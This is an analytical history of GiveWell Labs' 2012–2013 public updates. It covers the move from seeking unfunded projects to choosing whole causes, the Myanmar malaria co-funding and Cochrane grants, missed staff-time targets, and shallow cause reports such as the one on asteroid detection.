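# GiveWell Labs' progress updates of 2012 and 2013

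## What GiveWell Labs was and why GiveWell started it

GiveWell Labs was a research programme within GiveWell, a US nonprofit that evaluates charities and recommends the best to donors. GiveWell announced the programme in September 2011. GiveWell's main research looked for charities whose work had strong evidence behind it, which in practice meant global health, while GiveWell Labs could consider any kind of gift in any field. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and is now Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that has helped its founding donors give away more than $4 billion. During 2012 and 2013, the staff published a series of blog posts on what they had tried, what had gone badly and what they planned to do next.

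Holden Karnofsky, who launched GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007, wrote nearly all of those posts. He later became chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which he left in 2024. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell employee, led the first investigations of possible causes and now runs Coefficient Giving. Most of the grant money came from Good Ventures, a foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, created in 2011. The couple aimed to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, as Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*. Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, was the foundation's president, sat on GiveWell's board and worked on the investigations. GiveWell and Good Ventures worked together where their interests overlapped but stayed separate legal entities, and each kept full authority over its own funds, according to Good Ventures'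 *Teaming Up With GiveWell*. In most of the 2013 posts, "we" means both organisations.

### GiveWell's method from 2007 to 2011

On 20 July 2012, Karnofsky (2012) described two features of GiveWell's first years in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*. First, GiveWell had been passive. It found good existing organisations and supported them with no strings attached, whereas a more active funder would draw up its own strategy and pay charities to carry it out. Second, it had sought proven, cost-effective giving, where empirical evidence lets a donor be reasonably confident that a gift will improve lives, and by a good deal for the money. A top charity's activities had to be proven, cost-effective and scalable, and the charity had to be transparent enough for outsiders to check. By March 2013 GiveWell was calling these its "traditional criteria".

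The method changed during those years. At first GiveWell invited applications from a wide range of nonprofits and asked each to make its own case. The convincing evidence turned out to be about types of programme, such as handing out insecticide-treated bednets, and few charities had data of their own that added much. So in 2008 and 2009 the staff reviewed the research on aid programmes and listed the ones with the best support. By 2011 they often set a charity aside after a single phone call. They also considered groups outside the listed programmes that seemed to have a high upside, but found none promising enough to recommend. At the end of that year GiveWell ranked first the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, and second the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supports treatment for parasitic worms. Good Ventures gave them $500,000 and $250,000 respectively, as Tuna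 announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* that December.

Karnofsky's case that this search had nearly run dry can be set out in steps:

1. Strong evidence that carries over from one place to another exists for only a small set of programmes, concentrated in global health and nutrition.
2. GiveWell had worked intensively for more than three years to find every charity that focuses on those programmes.
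3. Of the charities it found, only the two at the top of its list both focused on such a programme, so that extra money would predictably buy more of it, and disclosed enough for a thorough evaluation.
4. GiveWell should therefore not expect to find further top charities in the near future.

The scarcity in the third step puzzled GiveWell. Karnofsky's explanation was that governments usually deliver these programmes at large scale, and that big funders tend to deal with governments directly, bringing in nonprofits only for particular kinds of support. Charities also rarely confine themselves to one programme. When GiveWell asked what a charity would do with more unrestricted money, it often listed several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred. Karnofsky had expected nonprofits to work like companies, making their own plans and then looking for backers. He concluded that funders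 often set the agenda. He thought this was because an investor who backs a bad plan loses money, while a foundation that does so suffers only the consequences it chooses to impose on itself, and so has little reason to defer to anyone.

A passive funder needs charities with plans of their own, and there were few of these. Funding only proven programmes reduced the number further, because each charity's plan also had to come from a short list.

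Karnofsky also considered what GiveWell could do if it kept both features. It could wait for new charities to emerge, hoping that the money flowing to its existing picks would encourage them. That would take less work than before, so GiveWell would either shrink or spend the spare time on things like extra site visits. Or it could look into areas such as clean water and surgery, where it expected weaker evidence or less good per dollar but might at least find more places to send money if donations kept growing. He rejected both options because they left too much potential impact "on the table". This last step is the weakest, because he gave good reasons to think that more of the old search would yield little but almost none to think that a wider search would yield more, which he claimed only as a possibility.

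### The launch of September 2011

When it launched GiveWell Labs ten months earlier, GiveWell had given narrower reasons. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, published on 8 September 2011, Karnofsky (2011) named two constraints that the new arm would escape. GiveWell had been declaring its areas of focus in advance and disqualifying charities that fell outside them. It had also been recommending charities without knowing how much money would follow, so it could only choose groups able to use almost any sum well, which "drastically narrowed" the options. GiveWell Labs would be open to any opportunity, "no matter what form and what sector". Donors had committed at least $1 million before anyone had chosen a project, so GiveWell could now offer a known sum for a specific piece of work. GiveWell planned to spend about 25% of its research time on GiveWell Labs and the rest on its established search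 for international aid charities.

Four days later, Karnofsky (2011) set out two goals in *Why GiveWell Labs?*. One was to find better giving opportunities, including projects GiveWell had come across before but could not recommend because they needed a single funder to pay the whole cost. The other was to be useful to people who give millions. GiveWell reached more people giving $100 than people giving $10,000, but far fewer than a hundred times as many, so the larger gifts made up most of the money GiveWell influenced. Yet its existing research best suited people who gave less than $1 million a year. Anyone giving more could pay for whole projects and had choices that GiveWell did not study.

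He acknowledged that working across so many fields had drawbacks. It is hard to compare very different projects by consistent principles, and a funder who tries may end up giving on whims. Specialists also build up contacts and learn from the failures in their field. But he argued that the choice of field could affect how much good a donor does more than any other factor, so a newcomer who guesses at a field and sticks with it takes a serious risk. The best field can also change quickly. He wrote that medical research for poor countries may have been an excellent choice before the Gates Foundation arrived, and guessed that there had been drastically fewer opportunities since.

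GiveWell's approach was still passive after it launched GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky hoped for a "low-touch" approach in which GiveWell would give people with ideas money but no other support. GiveWell came to favor a more active role only later, after it had tried working with large foundations.

In a paper for its board in the summer of 2012, GiveWell (2012) said it had been considering project funding as early as February 2011, independently of its relationship with Good Ventures. That is some evidence that GiveWell did not change course to suit one rich foundation, though serving very large donors in general was openly one of the two goals.

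In February 2012, *GiveWell's Plan for 2012* (Karnofsky 2012) made progress on GiveWell Labs the year's top priority, slightly ahead of finding more top charities. A year without new top charities would be "highly undesirable" but not a catastrophe, because the existing ones could still absorb a lot of money.

### Three objections and GiveWell's replies

In *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction*, published on 22 June 2012, Karnofsky (2012) responded to three concerns held by people who had followed GiveWell for its careful advice on global health. His replies combine arguments that readers could assess immediately with promises that they could judge only by GiveWell's later conduct.

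The first worry was that GiveWell would lose its objectivity. It had been a neutral third party because it only recommended other people's organisations. If it began to design projects and restrict money to them, it might favour its own designs or stop looking for good charities altogether. Karnofsky promised that the site's main pages would clearly separate charities recommended for unrestricted support from projects that GiveWell had designed. He argued that refusing all restricted funding would shut out good options. For instance, GiveWell was considering grants to particular teams within UNICEF. Such a grant is formally restricted, but the team would spend the money at its own discretion, and GiveWell could not have found the opportunity by asking UNICEF as a whole what it would do with more money.

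The promised line would let donors discount GiveWell's own projects, but it would not stop staff from spending too much time on them. On that risk, Karnofsky said only that GiveWell much preferred hands-off, unrestricted giving, had no capacity to manage projects, and might never make a restricted grant. This preference was a weak safeguard, because Karnofsky explained in the same post why GiveWell might have to act against it.

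Others feared that GiveWell would spread itself too thin, and urged it to "stick to our knitting". Karnofsky replied that GiveWell was young and that people valued it more for its fresh approach to giving than for expertise in global health, which he said it did not have. GiveWell thought global health was the most promising cause on the information available, but it was not confident of this, and it would fail in its mission of finding the best opportunities if it never examined other causes. He added that the staff was growing and that GiveWell expected to spend at least as much time on global health over the next few years as it had over the last few. This is a good argument for examining other causes, but it does not answer the other half of the objection, which was that global health has unusually good data and feedback, so GiveWell could find out when it was wrong.

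The third worry, about fields where measurement is hard, involved the same difficulty. One example was meta-research, or efforts to improve the incentives and practices of academic research. With less evidence and more distant goals, GiveWell would rely more on intuition and might become less systematic and less open. Karnofsky agreed that this was "a real risk". He argued that the best opportunities need not lie where measurement is easiest, and that GiveWell could hardly urge openness on all of philanthropy if it was open only in the easiest field. These are reasons to want transparency in hard fields, but they don't show that it is possible. For that he relied on a promise that GiveWell would discuss publicly how it was thinking, why it recommended what it did, which assumptions mattered most and how its projects turned out. Two years later, GiveWell's *Challenges of transparency* reaffirmed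 the commitment but said that GiveWell no longer found it mysterious that openness is so rare among funders.

### The posts by date

Six posts carry most of the story. Karnofsky wrote the first five, and the sixth belongs to GiveWell's annual review of its own work.

- 9 May 2012: *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012) names four causes to examine first, namely global health and nutrition, scientific research, meta-research, and global catastrophic risks (threats that could cause a major worldwide disaster).
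- 24 April 2013: *GiveWell Labs Update* (2013) reports less time spent than hoped, describes the attempt to join larger foundations in paying for their projects, and proposes studying whole causes in place of single projects.
- 30 May 2013: *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) defines a cause and plans investigations at two depths.
- 26 September 2013: *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* counts ten published "shallow" investigations and lists seven candidates for deeper work.
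- 10 October 2013: *Deep Investigations of New Causes* (2013) explains why GiveWell would now make lightly vetted grants of around $100,000 in order to learn.
- 5 March 2014: the review by GiveWell (2014) looks back on 2013, by the end of which the count stood at 19 shallow and two medium-depth investigations, and sets goals for 2014.

Karnofsky's posts of April and September 2013 first appeared under the same title, and their web addresses are also easy to confuse. An address ending in "update-2" leads to the April post on Coefficient Giving's site but to the September post on the older Open Philanthropy site, so only the date reliably distinguishes them.

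### Changes of name

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project on 20 August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that GiveWell and Good Ventures wanted a name that did not belong to only one of them, and that the work was becoming very different from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities. At that point the project was only a name, a logo and a website, and its staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organisation on 1 June 2017, as Karnofsky (2017) announced in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, and later went by Open Philanthropy. It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna now chairs Coefficient Giving and still sits on GiveWell's board, according to GiveWell's page on the relationship (GiveWell, 2017, last updated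 December 2025).

In 2014, the word "open" stood for both a willingness to consider many causes and openness about the work itself. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts. That degree of transparency "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Coefficient Giving still counts sharing its reasoning among its values, but no longer treats it as central to its identity. This is a partial retreat from what Karnofsky promised in June 2012.

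## What GiveWell Labs said it got wrong

By the spring of 2013, GiveWell had admitted that its first plan for GiveWell Labs did not work and that its staff had spent far less time on the programme than they intended. More time would not have made the plan work, though the lack of it would have slowed progress under any plan.

### Asking for the best unfunded projects

GiveWell's *Challenges of passive funding* describes a spectrum from passive funders, who choose among other people's plans, to active funders, who help set the strategy and partly manage the groups that carry it out. GiveWell preferred to be as passive as it could, because a good charity usually knows its field better than a donor does and people work better on a plan they believe in. So it first thought of asking large charities and foundations for the "best projects that aren't already funded".

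None of the charities had a detailed project write-up ready to offer GiveWell. GAVI, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, wanted unrestricted money to respond to opportunities as they arose. Two nutrition groups, GAIN and the Micronutrient Initiative, listed many projects in very broad terms and asked which ones interested GiveWell. Charities produced detailed write-ups for a particular funder, usually with that funder's help. Every project proposal GiveWell had seen from a large organisation had been written this way.

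A passive funder could not judge a project without a detailed write-up, but asking for one already signalled interest, so the funder had to know what it wanted before it had anything to compare. GiveWell thought this might also explain why its open invitation to charities in 2007 had worked poorly.

Foundations did have specific proposals, but GiveWell often could not tell whether these needed more money. The Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research, said it rarely had projects that were ready to start but unfunded. The search failed even in the field GiveWell knew best. Good Ventures' *Searching for Funding Gaps in Immunization and Micronutrient Delivery* describes long discussions with nonprofits, government aid agencies and foundations that found no way to pay for more delivery of vaccines, iodised salt or vitamin A. Governments and international bodies already put a lot of money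 into these programmes.

GiveWell now also thought that funders set the agenda because they both provide a nonprofit's capital and decide whether its project succeeded, whereas a company earns its revenue from customers. People therefore tend to develop the projects they think a funder will like. GiveWell had seen this happen with its own interest in meta-research. A professor who read its post on the subject offered to write a proposal for a new group, which he had long wanted to do but had put off because he knew of no likely funder. Dario Amodei, then an academic, started a group called Vannevar to make scientific research more efficient, partly because he knew that a funder might want his observations. These two cases are decent evidence that a funder who states an interest will hear new ideas, though not yet that the ideas are good.

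GiveWell concluded that a field could be short of money even if nobody in it had a project ready to fund. It largely stopped looking across all fields for outstanding projects and turned to strategic cause selection, which means choosing whole fields by their potential impact and their lack of other funders. This seems to me the right reading of the evidence, but a funder who accepts it can no longer rely on a lack of projects, one of the simplest signs that a field cannot use more money. GiveWell acknowledged that it would need other, perhaps rougher, ways to tell.

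### The malaria project in Myanmar

Good Ventures also tried co-funding, which meant helping a larger foundation pay for a project the foundation had chosen. It hoped to benefit from the foundation's search for projects and to learn how the foundation picked and monitored its grants. Good Ventures' *Co-Funding with the Gates Foundation* describes the first attempt. Three teams at the Gates Foundation offered ten projects, with estimated costs from $250,000 to $35 million. Good Ventures chose one run by Population Services International (PSI), a global health nonprofit, to slow the spread of drug-resistant malaria in Myanmar. Many patients there took the drug artemisinin on its own, which favours resistant parasites. PSI planned to subsidise pills that combine it with a second drug.

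Good Ventures thought this project was the most likely of the ten to produce data on its own impact. The Gates malaria team also clearly preferred it, and stressed that PSI might have to scale it back for lack of money. The funding gap looked precise. According to Open Philanthropy's *Containment of Artemisinin Resistance in Eastern Myanmar*, the project would cost about $35 million over three years, and the Gates Foundation and the British government had committed about $27.5 million. Good Ventures gave $1 million in August 2012, which left about $6.5 million to raise.

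A month later, Chris White of PSI told Tuna and GiveWell staff that he could not predict how much more money the project would need. GiveWell's *Conversation between Chris White (PSI Myanmar), Cari Tuna (Good Ventures), and Elie* (2012) records his reasons. The government's ban on artemisinin sold alone had missed one version of the drug. The market share of PSI's partner, a supplier that had sold the banned version, had fallen from 70–80% to around 2%. The combination pills last only two years, so PSI could not sensibly buy them faster than it could sell them. PSI was considering spending part of the Good Ventures money on a larger trial of diagnostic tests. Open Philanthropy's *Update on Co-Funding Grant to Population Services International Myanmar* (2013) explains that by April 2013 Good Ventures and GiveWell no longer claimed to know whether the project had needed extra money.

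The grant was not necessarily a waste, since the overall gap seemed unchanged in September 2012, with only the timing in doubt, and PSI needed money for the tests. But Good Ventures had relied on what the Gates Foundation and PSI told it about the need. PSI had learned of the hole in the ban in June, two months before the grant, and a funder who knew the Myanmar drug market might have asked about it.

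Clear data from the project also came to look somewhat less likely. Coefficient Giving's *Update on Co-Funding Grant to Population Services International Myanmar* (2013), from November of that year, reports that the project seemed to be on track after a late start. It adds that PSI's household surveys were unlikely to show whether people had switched drugs, because most respondents could not say which medicine they had taken for their last fever. PSI replied that the answers of those who did remember were still useful and that its surveys of drug sellers could track the change.

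In April 2013, Karnofsky wrote that co-funding had been partly successful as a way to "learn from the pros". GiveWell Labs had learned how common active funding is among large foundations. The Gates Foundation, for example, had helped to create GAVI and several of its other major grantees. GiveWell Labs had also learned that foundation staff find grants mainly by networking intensively in their field and making their priorities known. But the co-funded projects were hard to judge, both before and after funding, and the case for them rested largely on the partner foundation's opinion.

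In its March 2014 review, GiveWell said it would still co-fund within areas that interested it, but no longer saw co-funding as an important way to learn about a foundation. It mentioned this change only in a parenthesis, although in September 2013 Karnofsky had promised a reflection on co-funding. The decision makes sense, because most of what GiveWell had learned about active funding came from conversations, which don't require a $1 million grant.

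### The Cochrane grant

In the same summer, GiveWell tried to judge a much smaller project for itself. The Cochrane Collaboration is an international network that reviews medical research, and GiveWell had long used its reviews as a main source on health programmes. In April 2012, Kay Dickersin of the US Cochrane Center told Karnofsky the centre was struggling to raise unrestricted money. GiveWell staff spent a day there in May and left thinking the centre might soon be unable to keep even minimal staff.

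GiveWell already respected Cochrane's work, so its main uncertainty was why nobody else was funding the US centre. *US Cochrane Center (USCC) gets our first “quick grant” recommendation* (2012) explains that a likely funder might already plan to support the centre, or might have a good reason not to. A grant made sense only if GiveWell found the likely funders' reasons for not supporting the centre unconvincing. Studying the centre more closely could not reveal those reasons, so over about six weeks GiveWell, with help from Good Ventures, approached the Gates and Hewlett foundations, the Wellcome Trust, three US government health bodies and the World Health Organization.

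GiveWell Labs concluded that the Cochrane centre was "structurally underfunded". Large funders often organise their giving around particular diseases, but the centre needed money to train and support the volunteers who write Cochrane's reviews. Good Ventures gave $100,000, which was enough to keep minimal staff but far less than the centre wanted.

GiveWell had permission to publish notes from only one of the funders, the Wellcome Trust, so readers could not check most of the conversations behind the decision. One of the experts it consulted was a co-chair of Cochrane's steering group, and another had worked with Cochrane. After the grant, GiveWell was still asking whether some other part of Cochrane would have been a better recipient. It acknowledged how much it did not know, and called this a "quick grant", made after far less research than usual because speed was valuable in itself.

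Karnofsky later described the attempt to evaluate Cochrane as "an instructive experience". GiveWell knew the organisation's work well but still had to survey the funders around it to understand its basic situation. The survey also made GiveWell better able to judge other grants in medical meta-research, so it chose that field for its first longer investigation. Six weeks is a long time to spend investigating one $100,000 grant, but it is much more reasonable if GiveWell can use what it learns to judge the next ten.

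### From charity to project to cause

GiveWell first compared charities because its traditional criteria could apply to a charity in any field. It switched to projects when it launched GiveWell Labs, because many charities do such varied work that a donor may want to support only one part of it. Karnofsky's extreme example was a university, where a donor might fund one professor's research but would not give the institution unrestricted money.

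In May 2013 he explained why GiveWell had changed its focus again, this time to causes. He defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people working on them tend to deal with each other and judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. His main reason, which Cochrane illustrated, was that GiveWell could rarely judge a project without understanding its field. In unfamiliar fields, its opinion of a proposal swung sharply with each new piece of information. He added that a funder might have to commit to a cause before good projects appeared, and that building relationships and learning from failed attempts could take several years.

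Karnofsky also pointed out that nearly every major foundation organizes its work by cause. This is a weak argument coming from him, because he had argued a year earlier that foundations suffer no consequences for a bad strategy except those they impose on themselves. If that is true, their habits are little evidence of what works.

Karnofsky accepted that there were other ways to give well. A donor could fund anything with strong evidence, but such programmes are rare and mostly in global health. Backing outstanding people can also work, though he thought it hard to do systematically beyond one's own network. A reader, Jonathan Mark, suggested judging organisations, because an excellent one would probably pick a good cause. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that many very capable people had not thought much about which cause to work on. Much of the case for starting with causes depends on this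 reply, because if capable people reliably chose the most valuable problems, a funder could just look for capable people.

A more active funder can also do more damage. Sarah Caldwell, commenting on GiveWell's post about passive funding, cited the Gates Foundation's push for small schools, which she called "worse than fruitless" because it took time and energy away from things that might have helped. She argued that a failed charitable project may leave the people it was meant to help worse off, whereas a failed business idea loses investors' money but at least gives customers a product.

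Karnofsky called Caldwell's concerns legitimate. He replied that the Gates Foundation also had impressive successes, such as GAVI, and that he would not want to pass up big opportunities just because a similar approach could do harm. He added that passive funding could also do harm if it supported an over-aggressive organisation. He hoped to treat active funding as one possible tool while "remaining cautious about its dangers". This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to rule out active funding. But Caldwell's point was about who bears the consequences of a failure, and Karnofsky did not say how GiveWell would notice that it was wasting other people's time, or what would make it stop.

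### Lost staff time in 2012

GiveWell Labs was GiveWell's top priority for 2012, but by February 2013 GiveWell had made only two grants through it, for Myanmar and Cochrane, totalling $1.1 million. GiveWell blamed "a smaller allocation of staff time than intended".

Part of the problem was hiring. GiveWell had hoped to have eight full-time employees by the end of the year but had five, plus one part-timer (GiveWell 2013). It also started its review of GiveDirectly late. GiveDirectly is a charity that gives cash to poor people, and it became one of GiveWell's top charities in November 2012. The review began in mid-September, and GiveWell had hoped to publish its recommendations by 1 November. It missed that date, and because of the rush the two founders did more of the review themselves, which left them less time for GiveWell Labs.

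The larger cause was GiveWell's decision to put enough work into its traditional research to "meet demand" and to give priority to new causes beyond that. Karnofsky admitted in *GiveWell’s Plan for 2013* (21 February 2013) that this "did not work well". Meeting demand came first, but it arguably meant investigating the top charities deeply as well as finding them, and there was no limit to how deep an investigation could go. During 2012 the staff re-examined the evidence on bednets, insecticide resistance and deworming, which took a significant amount of the founders' time.

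In March, he added that none of this work had changed GiveWell's recommendations, except for the addition of GiveDirectly, and he took this as a strong sign of inefficiency. That is a little harsh, because confirming a recommendation is still useful to the people who follow it, and nobody could have known in advance that the bednet evidence would hold up. His argument is stronger when applied to the next year's work, because GiveWell could expect to learn less from checking again.

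### The reader survey

Karnofsky had believed that a sizable part of GiveWell's audience valued its traditional charities and had no interest in new causes. The February post therefore invited readers to take a survey. The results appeared on 14 March 2013, when Karnofsky (2013), in *Update on GiveWell’s Plans for 2013*, gave three figures for respondents who were "interested in or open to" different kinds of research:

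- Over 95% accepted at least one category clearly outside GiveWell's traditional work.
- Over 90% accepted at least one category with no direct connection to evidence-backed programmes, which excluded even research to produce better evidence.
- About 70% were interested in or open to the four areas that GiveWell expected to be most controversial, namely three related to political advocacy and one on global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky's wording leaves it unclear whether this means any of the four or all of them.

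These thresholds are easy to meet. A reader who was mildly open to one new category and indifferent to the rest would count towards the first figure. The survey is therefore evidence against there being a large group hostile to everything new, but it provides little evidence about how readers would want GiveWell to divide its time, which was the decision GiveWell faced.

The respondents were also self-selected. GiveWell linked to the survey on its blog and in an email to its mailing list, and wrote separately to most people it had on record as giving $10,000 or more in a year. Karnofsky found broadly similar results among donors and among large donors whose names he could verify. This eases the worry that the answers came from casual readers, but the large donors who replied had also volunteered, and he did not say how many people answered. He drew a modest conclusion from the figures, giving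 less weight to one argument against GiveWell Labs.

### The missed target for 2013

In the March post, GiveWell set a target for its staff as a whole to spend more research time that year on GiveWell Labs than on traditional work, but they did not meet it. GiveWell explained in March 2014 that it had hired more people than expected, and that most of the work on GiveWell Labs was too exploratory for junior employees to play a major part. The people it had in mind when it set the target had spent most of their hours on GiveWell Labs.

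GiveWell attributed the first year's shortfall to having too few staff and the second year's to having too many. The explanations are compatible, because it lacked senior people's time in particular. But the target, a share of total staff hours, was badly designed. GiveWell had planned to hire researchers who could take over its traditional work, and each one who did so would reduce GiveWell Labs' share of the hours, even if the founders spent every day on GiveWell Labs. A target for the hours of named people would have measured what GiveWell cared about. GiveWell reported only afterwards that it had met such a target, and it did not give the hours.

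### GiveWell's official list of mistakes

GiveWell keeps a public page of its mistakes, last updated in November 2025. The page leaves out missteps "where the main cost was to our productivity or growth", which would exclude the lost staff time. It lists the late start on GiveDirectly because that delayed advice to donors, but the entry does not mention the negative effect on GiveWell Labs that GiveWell described in February 2013.

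The page also has no entry on GiveWell Labs' method. The rule about productivity may not fully explain the omission. A 2015 version of the page had a wider scope and listed GiveWell's excessive reliance on open-ended grant applications in 2007 and 2008, which was much the same error as asking charities for their best unfunded projects, but it had no entry on GiveWell Labs either. Productivity also wasn't the main thing at stake in Myanmar, where Good Ventures gave $1 million partly because of a funding gap that it later doubted. The current page does include a November 2014 recommendation to Good Ventures that GiveWell came to think suboptimal. One can defend treating the two differently, since GiveWell never called the Myanmar grant a mistake and Good Ventures had made it partly to learn. Still, a donor who read only the official page would not find out that the first plan for GiveWell Labs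 had failed.

Two of the entries bear on this history. In 2007 GiveWell sorted charities into narrow causes, such as saving lives in Africa, so that it could rank the charities in each by a single measure, for example the cost per life saved. It also committed itself to one grant in each cause. Its board had high confidence in two of the applicants for saving lives in Africa and very low confidence in every applicant in the global poverty cause. Because of its commitment, GiveWell had to give equal grants to the top applicant in each cause and nothing to the second applicant the board had confidence in. Afterwards it grouped programmes by the people they served and the research needed to understand them, which is much closer to the definition of a cause that Karnofsky gave in 2013.

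The other entry concerns the June 2012 post on GiveWell's relationship with Good Ventures. GiveWell generally discussed sensitive announcements with a board member before publishing them, but did not do so with this one. GiveWell now says that the post was not clear enough, and that some readers asked whether the two organisations had merged. Karnofsky had written "This is a partnership, not a merger", but just before that he had said that they planned to "act as a single team".

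## How GiveWell Labs chose and investigated causes

GiveWell began comparing causes in 2012, about a year before it gave up on comparing projects. *Strategic Cause Selection*, a post that Open Philanthropy later republished, described how GiveWell thought most big foundations work. The founder or president picks a few fields "from the heart", and the staff then consult experts, write a strategy and look for grantees. In GiveWell's view, foundations did the staff's part reasonably well but gave little thought to the choice of fields, which it considered more important.

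### What makes a good cause

The post listed four marks of a good cause:

1. There is a clear picture of how the world could be, and a large gap between that and the world today. In global health, for example, most people in rich countries already have enough food and basic medical care, and many people elsewhere do not.
2. The people who would benefit cannot bring about the change without philanthropy, for example by paying for it or by putting pressure on their government.
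3. Few other strong philanthropic funders work on it.
4. The strong funders who do work on it get good results, which suggests that more good projects remain.

GiveWell's third and fourth criteria, a lack of funders and good results from existing funders, conflict. Because the Gates Foundation already funded global health, the cause did badly on the third but could do well on the fourth. GiveWell did not explain how to weigh the two criteria against each other. It also did not directly ask how likely a new funder was to make progress.

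On 9 May 2012, Karnofsky named four priority causes. He put global health and nutrition first because GiveWell already knew the field and expected to find opportunities there quickly. The second was scientific research, which had produced many of philanthropy's most impressive successes and whose discoveries people everywhere can use for a long time. The third was meta-research, which might make all of that research more useful. GiveWell knew of no foundation making a concerted push to get academics to replicate studies or share their data. The fourth was global catastrophic risks, where few foundations worked on anything except climate change.

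Karnofsky was "not at all confident" that these were the best causes, and had chosen them partly for what GiveWell could learn. He gave animal welfare low priority because the staff were mainly interested in helping people, and he did not plan to recommend policy advocacy in the near future. GiveWell reversed both decisions within 17 months.

By 30 May 2013, GiveWell had made the cause its unit of analysis, and Karnofsky had a simpler test of three questions: what problem the cause addresses, what a funder could do about it, and who already works on it. GiveWell wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money for their importance and tractability (how much progress a funder could hope to make). It planned to recommend causes before comparing all of them, and accepted that its early choices would be somewhat arbitrary.

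### Three depths of investigation

GiveWell asked these questions at increasing depth, and spent more time on a cause only if it still looked promising.

| Depth | Purpose | Planned time | Who did the work | Results by March 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Learn enough to compare many causes | About 20 hours | GiveWell staff, at first led by Alexander Berger | 19 reports |
| Medium-depth | Map a field's main organisations, funders and debates | About three months | GiveWell staff, though the plan was to use contractors | 2 reports |
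| Deep | Find major grants and someone to lead the work | No fixed time | GiveWell and Good Ventures staff, for lack of specialists | Partial investigations of criminal justice reform and labour mobility |

The planned times were rough, and climate change took far more than 20 hours because staff had to get to know a large scientific literature. At a staff meeting on 30 May, recorded in GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013), Berger described a quicker "super shallow" investigation, with 10 to 12 hours of work and conversations with two experts. Staff worried that this could leave them making arbitrary decisions while feeling more certain than if they had done no research. They thought the best protection was to choose the right experts.

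GiveWell wanted to use the method in fields it knew little about, where it could learn the most from two conversations. In those fields, it would also find it hardest to tell who the right experts were.

### An example: detecting asteroids

One of the first shallow reports, published in March 2013, was about finding asteroids that might hit the Earth. As Open Philanthropy (2013) explains, GiveWell picked the subject because an impact could be catastrophic and because scientists can measure this risk much better than others, such as the risk of nuclear war.

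**What is the problem?** Astronomers believed they had found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs, about 10 kilometres across. They had also found 911 of an estimated 981 wider than one kilometre, the smallest size likely to cause global damage. To estimate the remaining risk, scientists combined how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth, how many were still missing and how many people an impact would kill. In 2010 the US National Research Council estimated a long-run average of 91 deaths a year, though in nearly every year the actual number is zero. The estimate had once been over 1,000, and it fell because astronomers tracked most of the large asteroids and found that none of them threatened the Earth in the next few centuries.

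GiveWell's summary, "less than 100 fatalities a year", was cautious. The Council had assumed that 85% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre had been found, and that the undiscovered 15% accounted for about half the risk. According to GiveWell's own figures, only 7% were undiscovered. Reducing that half of the risk proportionally gives about 67 deaths a year, close to the 64 that Alan Harris, the scientist behind the Council's figure, suggested in 2012.

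**What are possible interventions?** The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit led by former astronauts, wanted to raise $450 million over 12 years for Sentinel, a space telescope that would find 90% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres. A donor could help pay for Sentinel or lobby a government to build a telescope.

**Who else is working on it?** In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of these smaller asteroids by 2020. Meeting the goal even ten years late would cost about $50 million a year, and NASA was getting about $20 million. But members of both parties had called for action or hearings after a meteor injured many people in Russia in February 2013, and GiveWell thought the issue was still on the government's agenda.

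GiveWell still did not know how reliable the damage estimates were, how long NASA would take with its existing funding, or what lobbying would cost and how likely it was to work. The lobbying question mattered most to a donor because the government's shortfall was about $30 million a year, and a modest campaign that closed it could have achieved roughly as much as Sentinel, which would have cost $450 million.

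The most useful figure for comparing asteroids with other causes appeared only in the footnotes. A summary of a talk by Harris put the cost of further surveys at about $2 million per death avoided, which matches a $1 billion programme that prevents 31 deaths a year for 16 years. If the resulting catalogue stayed useful for a century, the cost would fall to about $320,000 per death avoided. According to Berger's 2025 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, well-studied health programmes can save a life for about $5,000, so the surveys would still cost more than 60 times as much.

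B612 never built the Sentinel telescope. In 2015, NASA ended an agreement to provide technical help because B612 had not started developing the spacecraft, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* (2015). Foust's *B612 Studying Smallsat Missions to Search for Near Earth Objects* (2017) reports that by June 2017 B612 had dropped the telescope after struggling to raise the money, and was studying small satellites to look for smaller asteroids.

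NASA is now testing its own telescope, NEO Surveyor, which will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026). GiveWell was therefore right that the government had not abandoned the problem, though it moved slowly. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts progress towards the 2005 goal at 43%, with another 30 years to go at the current rate.

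### Output and what slowed it

GiveWell had published three shallow reports by the end of May 2013, ten by late September and 19 by March 2014. This was faster than the roughly one a month Berger had hoped for.

Medium-depth investigations went more slowly. The first grew out of GiveWell's interest in meta-research and mapped the open science community, which wants researchers to share their papers and data freely. It was the only one published by September 2013, when Karnofsky described two more, on geoengineering and criminal justice reform, as very close to completion. In March 2014 GiveWell still counted only two medium-depth investigations.

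GiveWell had planned to hire contractors for these longer studies, either experts in the subject or consulting firms that had done similar work for foundations, and to use its meta-research report as a template. Karnofsky expected good contractors to be hard to find and to need a lot of managing, so he thought them worth using only for long investigations. By September GiveWell had found no suitable contractors, and its own staff had done all the work.

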